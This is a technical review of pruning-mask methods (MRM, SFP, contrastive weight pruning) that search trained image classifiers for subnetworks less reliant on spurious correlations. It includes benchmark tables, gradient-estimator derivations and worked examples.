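# Learned pruning masks that search trained networks for subnetworks free of spurious correlations

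## Shortcuts, masks and how a mask is trained

An image classifier is a neural network whose weights, a large set of numbers, turn the pixels of a picture into a label. Training adjusts the weights until the network's labels agree with those in a training set. Sometimes an incidental feature of the pictures correlates with the label in that set, and the network comes to rely on it. It then fails on pictures where the correlation doesn't hold. Most remedies retrain the network. Since 2021, a smaller number of researchers have instead kept the weights fixed and searched for a mask, a set of on-off switches that disables parts of the network, in the hope that what remains ignores the incidental feature. If this works, trained networks could be repaired with little computation. It would also suggest, though not prove, that the network had learned the right feature along with the incidental one.

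### Groups, and what average accuracy hides

A spurious correlation, or shortcut, is a link that holds in the training data but not in general. The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each one onto a new background. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against ocean or lake and 5% against forest, while the landbirds have the opposite proportions. A classifier could therefore get 95% of the training images right from the background alone.

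The images fall into four groups by label and background. Images that follow the shortcut (waterbirds on water and landbirds on land) are bias-aligned, and those that contradict it (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water) are bias-conflicting. A group label, or bias label, records an image's background. Some mask searches need this label for every training image, while others need none.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds by minimising the average loss (a measure of how wrong the network's answers are) over the training set. This standard method is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The network got 97.3% of test images right on average, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. This gap is hard to see in the average because the rare groups are tiny. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, about 1.2%, so a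 network that got every such bird wrong would lose little more than one point of average accuracy. The problem doesn't show in training accuracy either, because the network classified all the training images correctly, including those 56.

Other training settings widen the gap between average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group fares worst. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% while the average stayed at 95.7%. After a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% and the average was 93.8%. All three networks look respectable by average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracies differ widely.

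Benchmarks with ten classes usually use a different measure, unbiased accuracy, which is accuracy on a test set with equally many images for every combination of label and spurious attribute. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) use such a set in *Learning from Failure*. Suppose each of ten digits has its own typical colour in training. Only one in ten images in the unbiased test set has its digit's typical colour, so a classifier that used only colour would score 10%, however well it had done in training. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, report a score close to this, 10.02%, for a network trained on digits whose background colour matched the digit 99.9% of the time.

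Nam and colleagues argue that a strong correlation does this damage only when the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature. They took coloured digits with a 99% match between digit and colour and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour. The digit network reached 50.3% unbiased accuracy, against 96.4% for a network trained on data without the correlation. The colour network lost almost nothing (99.97% against 100%), although the digit predicted the colour as well as the colour predicted the digit. The training losses fit their explanation, since loss on the bias-aligned images dropped quickly towards zero, while loss on the bias-conflicting images first rose and fell only later.

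### The image benchmarks

Unlike Waterbirds, whose images are composites of real photographs, CelebA consists of about 200,000 unaltered photographs of celebrity faces, labelled with yes-or-no attributes. The usual task is to predict whether the hair is blond. Gender is the shortcut, because most of the blond people are women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that the correlation is lopsided, since the many women without blond hair also break the shortcut, and therefore reports worst-group accuracy on this dataset.

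The remaining benchmarks are artificial, so their makers can set the strength of the correlation. Several add colour to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Coloured MNIST colours the digit itself, Biased MNIST colours the background, and Multi-Color MNIST colours the left and right halves of the background separately, each with its own correlation. Corrupted CIFAR-10 takes small photographs of ten kinds of object and damages each in a way that is correlated with its class. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) describes a version in which most cats appear with frost and most trucks with pixelation. At a 99.5% correlation, that paper's training sets contain only 249 bias-conflicting digits and 228 bias-conflicting photographs, or about two dozen per class.

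| Benchmark | Label | Spurious attribute | Correlation in training | Accuracy after standard training | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 95% in each class | 97.3% average, 60.0% worst-group | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 0.9% of images are blond men | 94.8% average, 41.1% worst-group | Sagawa and colleagues |
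| Coloured MNIST | digit | colour of the digit | 95% to 99.5% | 77.6% down to 35.3% unbiased | Nam and colleagues |
| Biased MNIST | digit | background colour | 99% to 99.9% | 88.5% down to 10.0% unbiased | Nahon and colleagues |
| Multi-Color MNIST | digit | two background colours | 99% left, 95% right | 58.9% unbiased | Nahon and colleagues |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | type of image damage | 95% to 99.5% | 45.2% down to 17.9% unbiased | Nam and colleagues |

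The baseline accuracies in the table vary considerably between papers, so a method's gain is meaningful only relative to the baseline in its own paper. For standard training on Coloured MNIST at 99%, Nam and colleagues report 50.3%, while Park and colleagues report 81.7%, and 43.1% in a side experiment with a different optimiser. On Biased MNIST at 99.7%, Nahon and colleagues report 46.0%. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory and with the same kind of network, reports 66.1%.

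Worst-group accuracy is also limited, because a high score on one set of rare examples may not carry over to another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits, but changes the make-up of the minority group between training and test. After this change, one earlier method lost about 34.7% in worst-group accuracy, though it had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data.

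### A switch for every weight

A mask is a set of switches, one for each weight in a trained network. The weights are frozen, and each weight w is replaced by w × b, where its switch b is either 0 or 1. The weights with b = 1 form a subnetwork, and the share of weights with b = 0 is the sparsity.

Finding a good mask is hard for two reasons. First, there are too many possible masks to try them all. The network that De Moura Matos and colleagues use for Biased MNIST has 531,210 weights, so it has 2 to the power 531,210 possible masks. Second, gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, does not apply. It runs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to work out how the loss would change if each number moved slightly, then adjusts each number slightly to reduce the loss. Mask entries cannot be adjusted slightly because each has only two possible values.

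In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained masks to find out which weights in a network perform which functions. Several later searches for shortcut-free subnetworks adopted their procedure. In one test, they trained a recurrent network to add two separate pairs of numbers, froze it, and trained a mask on the first pair alone. With that mask on, the network added the first pair perfectly and got 1% on the second. With the mask inverted, so that only the rejected weights remained, it got 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second. The mask had separated two functions in the same set of weights. Researchers working on debiasing hope to separate recognising a bird from recognising the background in the same way.

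Their procedure gives each weight a trainable score l, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability of keeping the weight:

σ(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

A score of 0 means a probability of one half. Csordás and colleagues start every weight at 0.9, which corresponds to a score of about 2.2, so that training begins with most of the network in place. (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, restate the method but put the starting value of the score itself at 0.9. Taken literally, that is a keep-probability of only 0.71.)

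Next the procedure needs to draw a switch at random with that probability, in a way that still lets a gradient reach the score. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) had introduced a smooth stand-in for a random choice among several categories. With just two categories, keep and drop, it becomes the Gumbel-sigmoid:

s = σ( (l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ )

U₁ and U₂ are random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the term that contains them is the difference between two draws of Gumbel noise. All the randomness comes from U₁ and U₂, and the score l enters through ordinary arithmetic, so s has a well-defined slope with respect to l. When the temperature τ is low, s lies close to 0 or 1, and as τ rises, s moves towards 0.5.

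The value s is a fraction, and a fractional switch would let training rescale weights, which could alter what the network computes rather than select a part of it. The forward pass therefore applies a hard threshold, with b = 1 if s > 0.5 and b = 0 otherwise. The threshold preserves the intended probability, σ(l), that b = 1. The condition s > 0.5 holds exactly when U₁ > U₂^(e^l). For a given U₂, this happens with probability 1 − U₂^(e^l), and averaging over U₂ gives 1 − 1/(e^l + 1), which equals σ(l).

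The threshold brings the old problem back, since its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The way round it is the straight-through estimator, which *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The forward pass uses the threshold, and the backward pass treats it as though it had passed its input along unchanged. In code this takes one line:

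b = stop(1[s > 0.5] − s) + s

The term 1[s > 0.5] is 1 if s is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The operator "stop" leaves a value unchanged but makes it a constant in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the two copies of s cancel, so b is exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass, only the last s contributes a gradient, which flows through it to the score.

Last comes pressure to remove weights. Without it, a weight that makes no difference to the task would simply keep its starting score. Csordás and colleagues minimise

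task loss + α × (sum of all scores l)

where α sets the strength of the pressure. The penalty pushes every score down at the same rate, so a weight survives only if the task loss pushes back. Park and colleagues penalise the absolute value of the score instead. That version pulls scores towards zero from either side, which means towards a keep-probability of one half, and leaves the final cut-off to do the removing. When training ends, the noise goes too: the finished mask keeps each weight whose probability is above one half and drops the rest.

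This training procedure does not by itself discourage shortcuts. If the task loss is the ordinary one on biased data, weights that carry information about the background lower it, so training tends to keep them. The methods differ mainly in how they change the task loss and in whether they fine-tune after pruning, which means further training the weights that the mask has kept.

### One gate by hand

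A weight of 0.5 might start mask training with a score of 2.197, a keep-probability of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. If the random draws are U₁ = 0.2 and U₂ = 0.7, their logarithms are −1.609 and −0.357. The ratio of these is 4.51, whose logarithm is 1.507. Subtracting 1.507 from the score leaves 0.690, and the sigmoid of 0.690 is 0.67. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the switch is on and the weight keeps its full value of 0.5. The shortcut formula gives the same result: e^2.197 is 9, and 0.7 to the ninth power is 0.04, which is below U₁.

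Suppose the backward pass shows that the loss rises by 0.4 for each unit increase in the effective weight. The slope of the loss with respect to the switch is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The slope of s with respect to the score is s(1 − s)/τ, which is 0.222 here, so the task contributes 0.2 × 0.222 = 0.044 to the gradient on the score. Adding α = 0.01 brings the total to 0.054. A gradient step of size 1 lowers the score from 2.197 to 2.143 and the keep-probability from 0.900 to 0.895. One step changes little, but if the weight keeps raising the task loss, thousands of steps will bring the score below zero.

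With U₁ = 0.02 and U₂ = 0.8, the same gate would have had s = 0.34, and the weight would have been off for that pass. Its score would still receive a gradient, because the slope of s there is again about 0.22. Training can therefore turn a weight back on after it has been off, which it could not do if the backward pass included the threshold.

The 2013 paper calls this gradient estimator biased and notes that it has the right sign for a single layer of thresholds, but that this is not guaranteed across several. Csordás and colleagues reply that their switches sit directly on the weights, so any path from the loss back to a score crosses at most one threshold and the errors cannot build up. The remaining argument for the estimator is that it works in practice. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), which uses the same combination of hard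 forward samples and soft gradients to simulate random reactions, also acknowledges the bias and reports that optimisation works regardless.

Their argument about temperature is less convincing. They say that τ can be chosen freely because it does not change the distribution of the switches and only rescales the gradient by 1/τ, which a modern optimiser corrects. But s also changes with τ. In the first draw above, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 would shrink the slope from 0.222 to about 0.010, whereas rescaling alone would raise it tenfold. This does not affect their results, because they used τ = 1 throughout.

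A random procedure might also give a different mask each time. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained 100 pairs of masks, using the same network and the same two-class CIFAR-10 task for both masks in a pair. On average, the weights that both masks kept amounted to 93% of the weights that at least one kept. This is reassuring for tasks the network already performs well. A subnetwork that ignores the shortcut is a more demanding target, because the full network does not ignore it and masks can produce useful behaviour even from random weights.

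### Masks over weights and masks over units

The procedure described so far is unstructured pruning, in which every weight has its own switch. Structured pruning puts the switch on a whole unit, or on a filter in an image network, and multiplies its output by 0 or 1. Nahon and colleagues try both, applying the same gate function to weights in one version and to neuron outputs in the other. With structured pruning, De Moura Matos and colleagues train 240 switches instead of 531,210 for the Biased MNIST network, and 3,840 instead of 11.2 million for the ResNet-18 they use on CelebA. They also omit the Gumbel noise and use a step function at zero as the gate, with a straight-through gradient.

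Removing whole units makes a network faster on ordinary hardware, whereas scattered zeros generally need special support. But removing units is less precise than removing individual weights. Csordás and colleagues chose to mask weights because two functions can share a unit while using different weights to reach it, so the unit does little more than pass signals along. Nahon and colleagues have a similar worry about shortcuts, that information about the background may be spread over many units that also carry information about the bird. No choice of whole units would then remove one and spare the other. Structured searches, which remove whole units, test whether trained networks mix information to that degree.

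All of this work borrows vocabulary from Frankle and Carbin (2018). *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* proposed that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork which, trained alone from the same starting weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most as many training steps. Frankle and Carbin find these "winning tickets" by training the network, removing the smallest weights and resetting the rest to their starting values. (They use "sparsity" for the share of weights that remain, while this report uses it for the share removed.) Their hypothesis is about which subnetworks can learn, whereas the functional lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a full network contains a subnetwork that performs better than the whole network outside the training distribution.

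## The first claim that biased networks contain unbiased subnetworks

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues proposed the functional lottery ticket hypothesis in 2021 in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* They also introduced Modular Risk Minimization (MRM), a procedure for finding subnetworks that do better than the full network when a spurious correlation no longer holds.

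Later papers disagree about what the original paper showed. Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, credit it with showing that a fully trained network contains subnetworks less prone to spurious correlations. Nahon and colleagues read the result more narrowly. They take it to show that it is possible in principle to select a network at initialisation that will avoid the biased feature, which doesn't guarantee that an already trained network contains such a subnetwork. The disagreement arises because one step of the procedure discards the trained weights.

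### Modular Risk Minimization

Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *REST*, describe MRM in three stages. The first is ordinary training: the full network starts from random weights w₀ and minimises cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, for a fixed number of steps. The second stage freezes the weights and trains a mask over them. Park and colleagues write its objective as

minimise over Θ: ℓ(S; W, Θ) + λ × (sum of |Θᵢ| over all weights)

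Here W is the frozen weights, Θ the mask scores, and S the examples used to train the mask. The term ℓ is the cross-entropy of the masked network, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The third stage keeps every weight whose score is above zero, resets them to their values in w₀, and trains the resulting subnetwork for as many steps as the full network was trained for. MRM alternates between the second and third stages until the subnetwork is sparse enough.

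Because of the reset, the finished subnetwork inherits only a pattern of connections from the full network, not its learned values. If the subnetwork then resists the shortcut, the pattern must make the shortcut harder to learn. But this doesn't show that part of the biased network was already computing the right answer. Nahon and colleagues therefore treat the case of an already trained network as open.

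Park and colleagues tested whether the reset is needed, using coloured digits with a 99% correlation and masks found with their own debiased loss. In one arm, they reset the surviving weights and trained them for 3,000 iterations. In the other, they pretrained the network for 2,000 iterations, pruned it, and trained the surviving weights for 1,000 more without resetting them. The reset arm was considerably more accurate than standard training, but the arm without a reset did better still, and its accuracy rose sharply within a few iterations. Park and colleagues conclude that the reset limits the gain. If so, the trained weights contain useful information that the pattern of connections alone does not.

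### Which data train the mask

MRM uses the ordinary loss, so only the examples in S can steer the mask away from the background. There are two very different choices for S.

The mask can be learned from data in which the shortcut doesn't hold, such as images with random backgrounds. A good mask found this way supports the claim that the network contains a subnetwork that does better than the whole. It is of little direct use for repair, since anyone with enough such images could train on them instead. The mask can also be learned from the same biased data that trained the network. A good mask found this way would support the more practical claim that the subnetwork can be found without knowing in advance what unbiased data look like.

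The evidence that unbiased subnetworks exist is stronger than the evidence for the other claim. According to Park and colleagues, observations of unbiased subnetworks up to 2022 relied mainly on guidance from truly unbiased samples. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) used out-of-distribution data to find sparse and "almost unbiased" subnetworks in a biased BERT language model, but masks trained on the biased data with the ordinary loss gave only small improvements. The study's masks left the weights at their trained values, so this evidence, unlike MRM's, is about the trained network itself.

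Tests on images gave the practical claim little support. Park and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues each ran MRM on strongly biased data and found that it performed about the same as standard training on most benchmarks. The likely reason, given by De Moura Matos and colleagues, is that bias-aligned examples dominate the cross-entropy.

Training a mask on biased data only weakly favours an unbiased subnetwork. Suppose a mask could isolate either a subnetwork that uses only the digit's shape or one that uses only its colour. If colour and digit match in 99% of the training images, the colour subnetwork gets 1% of them wrong. The shape subnetwork has the lower training error only if it gets fewer than 1% wrong, using frozen weights that were trained to work alongside the colour features. The sparsity penalty doesn't help much, since it penalises weights that carry colour and weights that carry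 shape equally.

### A shortcut that never fails

In the limiting case, a shortcut predicts every training label. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested MRM on such a dataset, MM-Dominoes. Each image shows two handwritten digits, one above the other like the halves of a domino. The upper digit is a 0 or a 1, the lower is a 7 or a 9, and in training either digit is enough to predict the label. The upper digit is easier to classify because a 0 and a 1 differ in the brightness of the middle pixels. At test time the upper digit is random, so only the lower one predicts the label.

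The subnetworks that MRM found on this dataset did no better than random guessing. Pagliardini and colleagues explain the failure by simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to settle on the simplest feature that fits the labels. They argue that the full network learns to ignore the lower half completely in the first stage of MRM, which leaves no unbiased subnetwork for the mask to find. They add that the method needs an imperfect shortcut, such as one that is only 90% predictive.

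Pagliardini and colleagues' results with standard training on similar datasets fit this account. On a test where chance is 50%, the standard network scored 52.9% when the lower half showed a coat or a dress and 50.0% when it showed a car or a truck. Networks could learn the lower halves, though. The group's method, D-BAT, trains a second network to agree with the first on the training images but disagree with it on unlabelled images in which the halves vary independently. The better network of each pair reached 94.8% on the clothes and 73.3% on the vehicles.

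Another reason to expect MRM to fail here, which they don't discuss, is that the upper half of every training image correctly indicates the label. Even if the network had learned to use both halves, minimizing cross-entropy on these images would not have pushed the mask to remove the upper-half weights. Unless the mask had already removed them, retraining after the reset would have favoured the upper half again.

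The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the practical claim when the shortcut is perfect, but weaker evidence against the existence of an unbiased subnetwork. If a network scores at chance, its output doesn't depend on the lower half of the image, but its inner layers may still carry some information about it. A sharper test would train the mask on images with random upper halves, so that the search would favor using the lower half if the network could extract any information from it.

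### Regularisers on single neurons

Two later methods are also based on the idea that structure matters, but they train the weights and the structure together instead of keeping the weights frozen. They are possible remedies for shortcuts, but their results provide little evidence about whether a biased network already contains an unbiased one.

Ashok and colleagues start from the idea that a good feature should be specialised, and that several later features should reuse it. They attach a keep-probability π to every weight and add two penalties to the training loss:

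S₁ = sum over neurons of (sum of π over the neuron's outgoing weights)²

S₂ = sum over neurons of √(sum of π² over the neuron's outgoing weights)

Suppose two neurons have four surviving outgoing connections in total, each with π = 1. If all four leave one neuron, S₁ is 16 and S₂ is 2. If two leave each neuron, S₁ falls to 8 and S₂ rises to 2.83. Penalizing S₁ therefore spreads connections out, which discourages later features from all drawing on the same input. Penalizing S₂ concentrates them and can remove every outgoing weight from a little-used neuron. The balance between these effects depends on the coefficient of each penalty.

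They tested the penalties on coloured digits whose colour correlation reverses at test time. In a convolutional network, adding the penalties to standard training raised accuracy from 35.23% to 38.20%. Adding them to invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features that relate to the label in the same way in every training environment, raised accuracy from 67.69% to 71.88%. A simpler network had similar gains of about three points. Switching from standard training to IRM raised accuracy far more, by 32 points in the convolutional network and 38 in the simpler one. On rotated digits, where accuracy was already at least 94%, the penalties added one point or less.

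Ashok and colleagues call these results preliminary and report them only for the two penalties combined. The penalties measure reuse by counting outgoing connections, without checking whether a feature is useful in several environments, so a shortcut present in every environment could feed many later neurons and survive.

### Pruning guided by low training loss

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*, argue that MRM depends on out-of-distribution data, which are rarely available in practice. They also object that it applies the same objective to all examples, so the pruning doesn't specifically target the shortcut. Their alternative, Spurious Feature-targeted Pruning (SFP), identifies training images with unusually low loss, on the assumption that the shortcut made them easy. It then suppresses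 the features that the network uses on those images.

The theory behind the criterion, which Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *SFP*, restate in revised form, approximates the network as a linear model trained with squared error. Let p be the share of bias-aligned images in the training set and q the share of bias-conflicting ones. Let σ measure how far the features of the two kinds of image overlap, with 1 meaning that they coincide. Training without any correction then leaves a gap in loss:

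loss on bias-conflicting images − loss on bias-aligned images ≈ (p² − q²)(1 − σ) + ε

The small term ε comes from the random starting weights. Because p and q add to 1, p² − q² equals p − q. The main term disappears if the two kinds of image are equally common or if their features coincide, and otherwise it grows with the imbalance. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that uniform training or pruning on highly biased data can only produce substructures that generalise less well than they could.

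The average loss over the whole set lies above the bias-aligned loss by q times this gap, or about q(p − q)(1 − σ). SFP therefore treats an image as dominated by the shortcut if its loss is lower than the previous iteration's average minus that amount. It has to estimate σ as training goes along, and the 2022 algorithm does so from the highest and lowest losses, setting 1 − σ to (highest − lowest)/(p² − q²). Substituting this makes most of the terms cancel, and the distance below the average becomes

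q × (highest loss − lowest loss)

For example, if 80% of the images are bias-aligned with a loss of 0.2 and the rest have a loss of 2.2, the average is 0.6. The distance is 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4, which puts the threshold at 0.2, the same as the bias-aligned loss. Real losses vary within each kind of image, and a single outlier can move the threshold a long way. Unlike the derivation, the 2022 pseudocode as printed flags images whose loss is below the average plus this distance, which would include some with above-average loss.

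For every flagged image, SFP adds a penalty η × f(x) to the loss, where f(x) is the network's final feature maps for that image. This weakens the network's responses to flagged images. SFP then decomposes the features into separate directions and removes the weakest ones, along with the matching channels of the network. The penalty applies to everything in a flagged image, including the digit or object. Wang and colleagues argue that useful features still survive if η stays below 2e, where e is the distance between the current feature maps and the true ones. Nobody knows the true feature maps during training, so this bound is hard to apply as it stands.

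SFP meets the objection about data only in part. It needs no bias label for individual images, but the 2022 algorithm takes p and q as inputs, so the user must know how common the bias-conflicting images are. The training set must also contain some of them. (Wang and colleagues call these images "out-domain" even when they belong to the training set.)

Wang and colleagues compared SFP with MRM on three datasets that place a digit or an object on a background tied to its class. Full-colored-mnist and Colored-object use ten plain colours, and Scene-object uses ten kinds of real scene. The training data had two environments, in which the background followed the class in 80% and 60% of images for the two coloured datasets, and in 90% and 70% for Scene-object. The remaining training backgrounds and all test backgrounds were random. They also combined both pruning methods with IRM, with REX, which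 evens out the loss across environments, and with DRO, which trains on the worst case.

| Training method | Full-colored-mnist: alone / with MRM / with SFP | Colored-object: alone / with MRM / with SFP | Scene-object: alone / with MRM / with SFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.20 / 80.95 / 84.29 | 59.19 / 60.65 / 61.01 | 27.40 / 26.74 / 28.41 |
| IRM | 77.96 / 89.32 / 89.93 | 62.88 / 64.52 / 65.80 | 36.88 / 36.92 / 38.10 |
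| REX | 87.80 / 92.19 / 93.42 | 64.72 / 64.52 / 66.08 | 36.71 / 36.66 / 37.91 |
| DRO | 62.89 / 80.52 / 85.24 | 66.76 / 66.18 / 68.44 | 31.31 / 29.38 / 31.78 |
| Unbiased training data | 94.04 | 75.78 | 45.51 |

SFP had the highest test accuracy in every comparison, ahead of MRM by 0.4 to 4.7 points. The abstracts give SFP's largest gain over a method without pruning as 23.35 points, but the largest in the table is 22.35, with DRO on coloured digits. The results have no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise. MRM lowered accuracy in five of the twelve combinations, all on the two object datasets.

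MRM improved on standard training by almost 19 points on the coloured digits, although it had hardly helped on the more strongly biased benchmarks. The number of counterexamples probably explains much of the difference. A subnetwork that relied only on background colour would misclassify 18% of the images in one training environment and 36% in the other, allowing for random colours that match by chance. At a 99% correlation, it would misclassify about 1%.

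SFP gains between 5.6 and 22.4 points over the unpruned methods on the digits, but only between 0.5 and 2.9 on the objects. Every method exceeds 99.6% training accuracy on both object datasets, and once a network fits nearly all its training images, their losses differ too little for a threshold to separate them well. *Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets* (2023) instead repeatedly revisits the weights that a mask has rejected, and reports better accuracy than MRM in almost all settings across seven benchmarks.

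## Contrastive weight pruning with mined counterexamples

Park and colleagues propose Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP), which relies on training images that are hard for a network, whereas SFP flags the unusually easy ones. DCWP first trains a separate network to depend on the shortcut and collects the images that this network gets wrong, which should include most of the bias-conflicting ones. It then trains a mask over the main network, counting these counterexamples more heavily, and fine-tunes the surviving weights from their trained values. If this works, a mask search needs neither unbiased data nor bias labels, a practical claim for which MRM gave little support.

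### A linear model of mask training

Park and colleagues motivate the method with a classifier small enough to analyse by hand. The label is +1 or −1. The input has one invariant feature, which always equals the label, and D spurious features. Each spurious feature independently equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. p is above one half in training but exactly one half in the test set, so the spurious features are noise there. The classifier outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its features. A mask keeps the invariant weight with probability π_inv and the i-th spurious weight with probability πᵢ. αᵢ is the i-th spurious weight divided by the invariant weight.

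Theorem 1 limits the error rates:

training error ≤ 2 exp( −2 (π_inv + (2p − 1) Σ αᵢπᵢ)² / (1 + 4 Σ αᵢ²) )

test error ≤ 2 exp( −2 π_inv² / (1 + 4 Σ αᵢ²) )

Both bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent, bounded terms strays far from its mean. When the label is +1, the average output, in units of the invariant weight, is π_inv + (2p − 1) Σ αᵢπᵢ. An error occurs when the output falls from this average to below zero. The denominator sums the squared widths of the terms' ranges. The invariant term varies between 0 and 1, and each spurious term between −αᵢ and αᵢ. In the test set, 2p − 1 is zero, so the spurious part of the average disappears.

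Raising any πᵢ lowers the training bound. Park and colleagues infer that a search on biased data will tend to keep spurious weights even under pressure to prune, leaving an unavoidable gap between training and test. The remedy in Theorem 2 is to mix in counterexamples, so that a spurious feature takes the value opposite to the label with probability φ and otherwise follows the biased distribution. The factor 2p − 1 in the training bound then becomes 2p(1 − φ) − 1, which reaches zero at φ = 1 − 1/(2p), or about 0.47 for p = 0.95. At that point the spurious features are random and the training and test bounds coincide.

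The theorems support a weaker claim. The test bound doesn't depend on the spurious keep-probabilities πᵢ, because its denominator uses the full, unmasked weights. It has the same value whether the mask keeps every spurious weight or none, so it can't show on its own that pruning them helps. A gap between two upper bounds also doesn't establish a gap between the two error rates, since either bound may be far above the rate it limits.

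### An example with three spurious weights

Suppose the invariant weight is 1, there are three spurious weights of 0.5, and each spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. The full classifier errs only when all three spurious features disagree with the label, because if even one agrees, the weight supporting the label is at least 1.5 and the weight against it is at most 1. All three disagree with probability 0.05³ in training, or once in 8,000 examples, and once in 8 when the spurious features are random. Pruning the three spurious weights removes every error in both settings, but on the biased training data that is only one error per 8,000 examples.

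Mask searches make the problem worse by minimising cross-entropy instead of the error count. Cross-entropy also falls when a classifier becomes more confident in its correct answers, and spurious weights add confidence on biased data. The table below compares three masks, treating the classifier's output as the log-odds of the label +1.

| Weights kept | Error, biased data | Error, random features | Cross-entropy, biased data | Cross-entropy, random features |
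|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.0125% | 12.5% | 0.098 | 0.385 |
| Invariant only | 0% | 0% | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Spurious only | 0.725% | 50% | 0.244 | 0.781 |

On the biased data, pruning the spurious weights more than triples the loss. Even a mask that keeps only the spurious weights has a lower loss than the correct mask, because the invariant weight is frozen and can't grow to make up for the lost confidence. With random features, the correct mask has the lowest loss of the three. Its loss falls below the full network's once each spurious feature agrees with the label less than about 59% of the time. A few extra counterexamples would therefore not be enough here. They have to cancel most of the correlation, which is a better argument for balancing the data than the theorems provide.

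The bounds do badly on the same example. When the mask drops the spurious weights, the training bound rises from 0.13 to 1.21, although the true training error falls to zero. The test bound is 1.21 with or without the mask, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to a fixed mask gives a more useful bound. Neither the pruned weights nor the invariant weight contributes any variation, so the test error is at most exp(−1/(2 Σ αᵢ²)), where the sum covers only the spurious weights that the mask keeps. This bound falls from 0.51 to 0.37, 0.14 and finally 0 as the mask removes the three spurious weights one by one.

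### Why training leaves the spurious weights large

Park and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and training time, a linear classifier trained under an exponential loss would come to rely on the invariant feature. Each spurious weight settles at ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 for p = 0.95, while the invariant weight grows without limit, so every ratio αᵢ tends to zero. But the invariant weight grows only with the logarithm of training time, and once the spurious weights have settled, a factor of [4p(1 − p)]^(D/2) slows it further. With 15 spurious features, this factor is 0.74 at p = 0.6 and about four millionths at p = 0.95. Growth slows because the spurious features already classify almost every example with confidence, which leaves very little loss to push the invariant weight up.

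They also simulated the 15-feature case, training for 500 passes through the data. As p went from 0.6 to 0.99, the average spurious weight rose to about the size of the invariant weight, so ordinary pruning by size would not be able to distinguish the two.

The model is kinder to pruning than an image network is likely to be, because each spurious feature has a weight of its own.

### Mining counterexamples from a biased network

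Balancing the data requires knowing which images break the shortcut. Without bias labels, DCWP uses the images a network misclassifies as a proxy, as does *Just Train Twice* (2021). That method trains an ordinary network for a limited number of steps, collects the training images that network misclassifies, and trains a second network with those images repeated many times.

The resulting error sets contain most of the rare images, but these are a minority of each set. On Waterbirds, the error set in *Just Train Twice* contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. On CelebA, it contained 94.7% of the blond men, who made up 9.4% of the set. Both groups were still far more common in the error sets than in the training data, where they made up 1.2% and 0.9%.

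Some of the other images were in the error set because their label is rare. Blond women follow the shortcut, yet they were 5.4 times as common in the CelebA error set as in the training set. In the Waterbirds error set, waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common as in the training set, and removing them from the error set lowered the final worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Upweighting a network's mistakes thus partly corrects for rare labels, which are a separate problem from the shortcut. DCWP may also do this on CelebA, though not on the benchmarks whose ten classes are about equally common.

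To get cleaner errors, Park and colleagues follow Nam and colleagues in making the first network more biased than ordinary training would. They train it with generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

loss = (1 − p_y^q) / q

Here p_y is the network's probability for the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1, which Park and colleagues set to 0.7. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. (*Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024), which also starts from a GCE-trained network, mistakenly places this equivalence at q = 1.) GCE's gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^q, so images that the network already gets right count for more.

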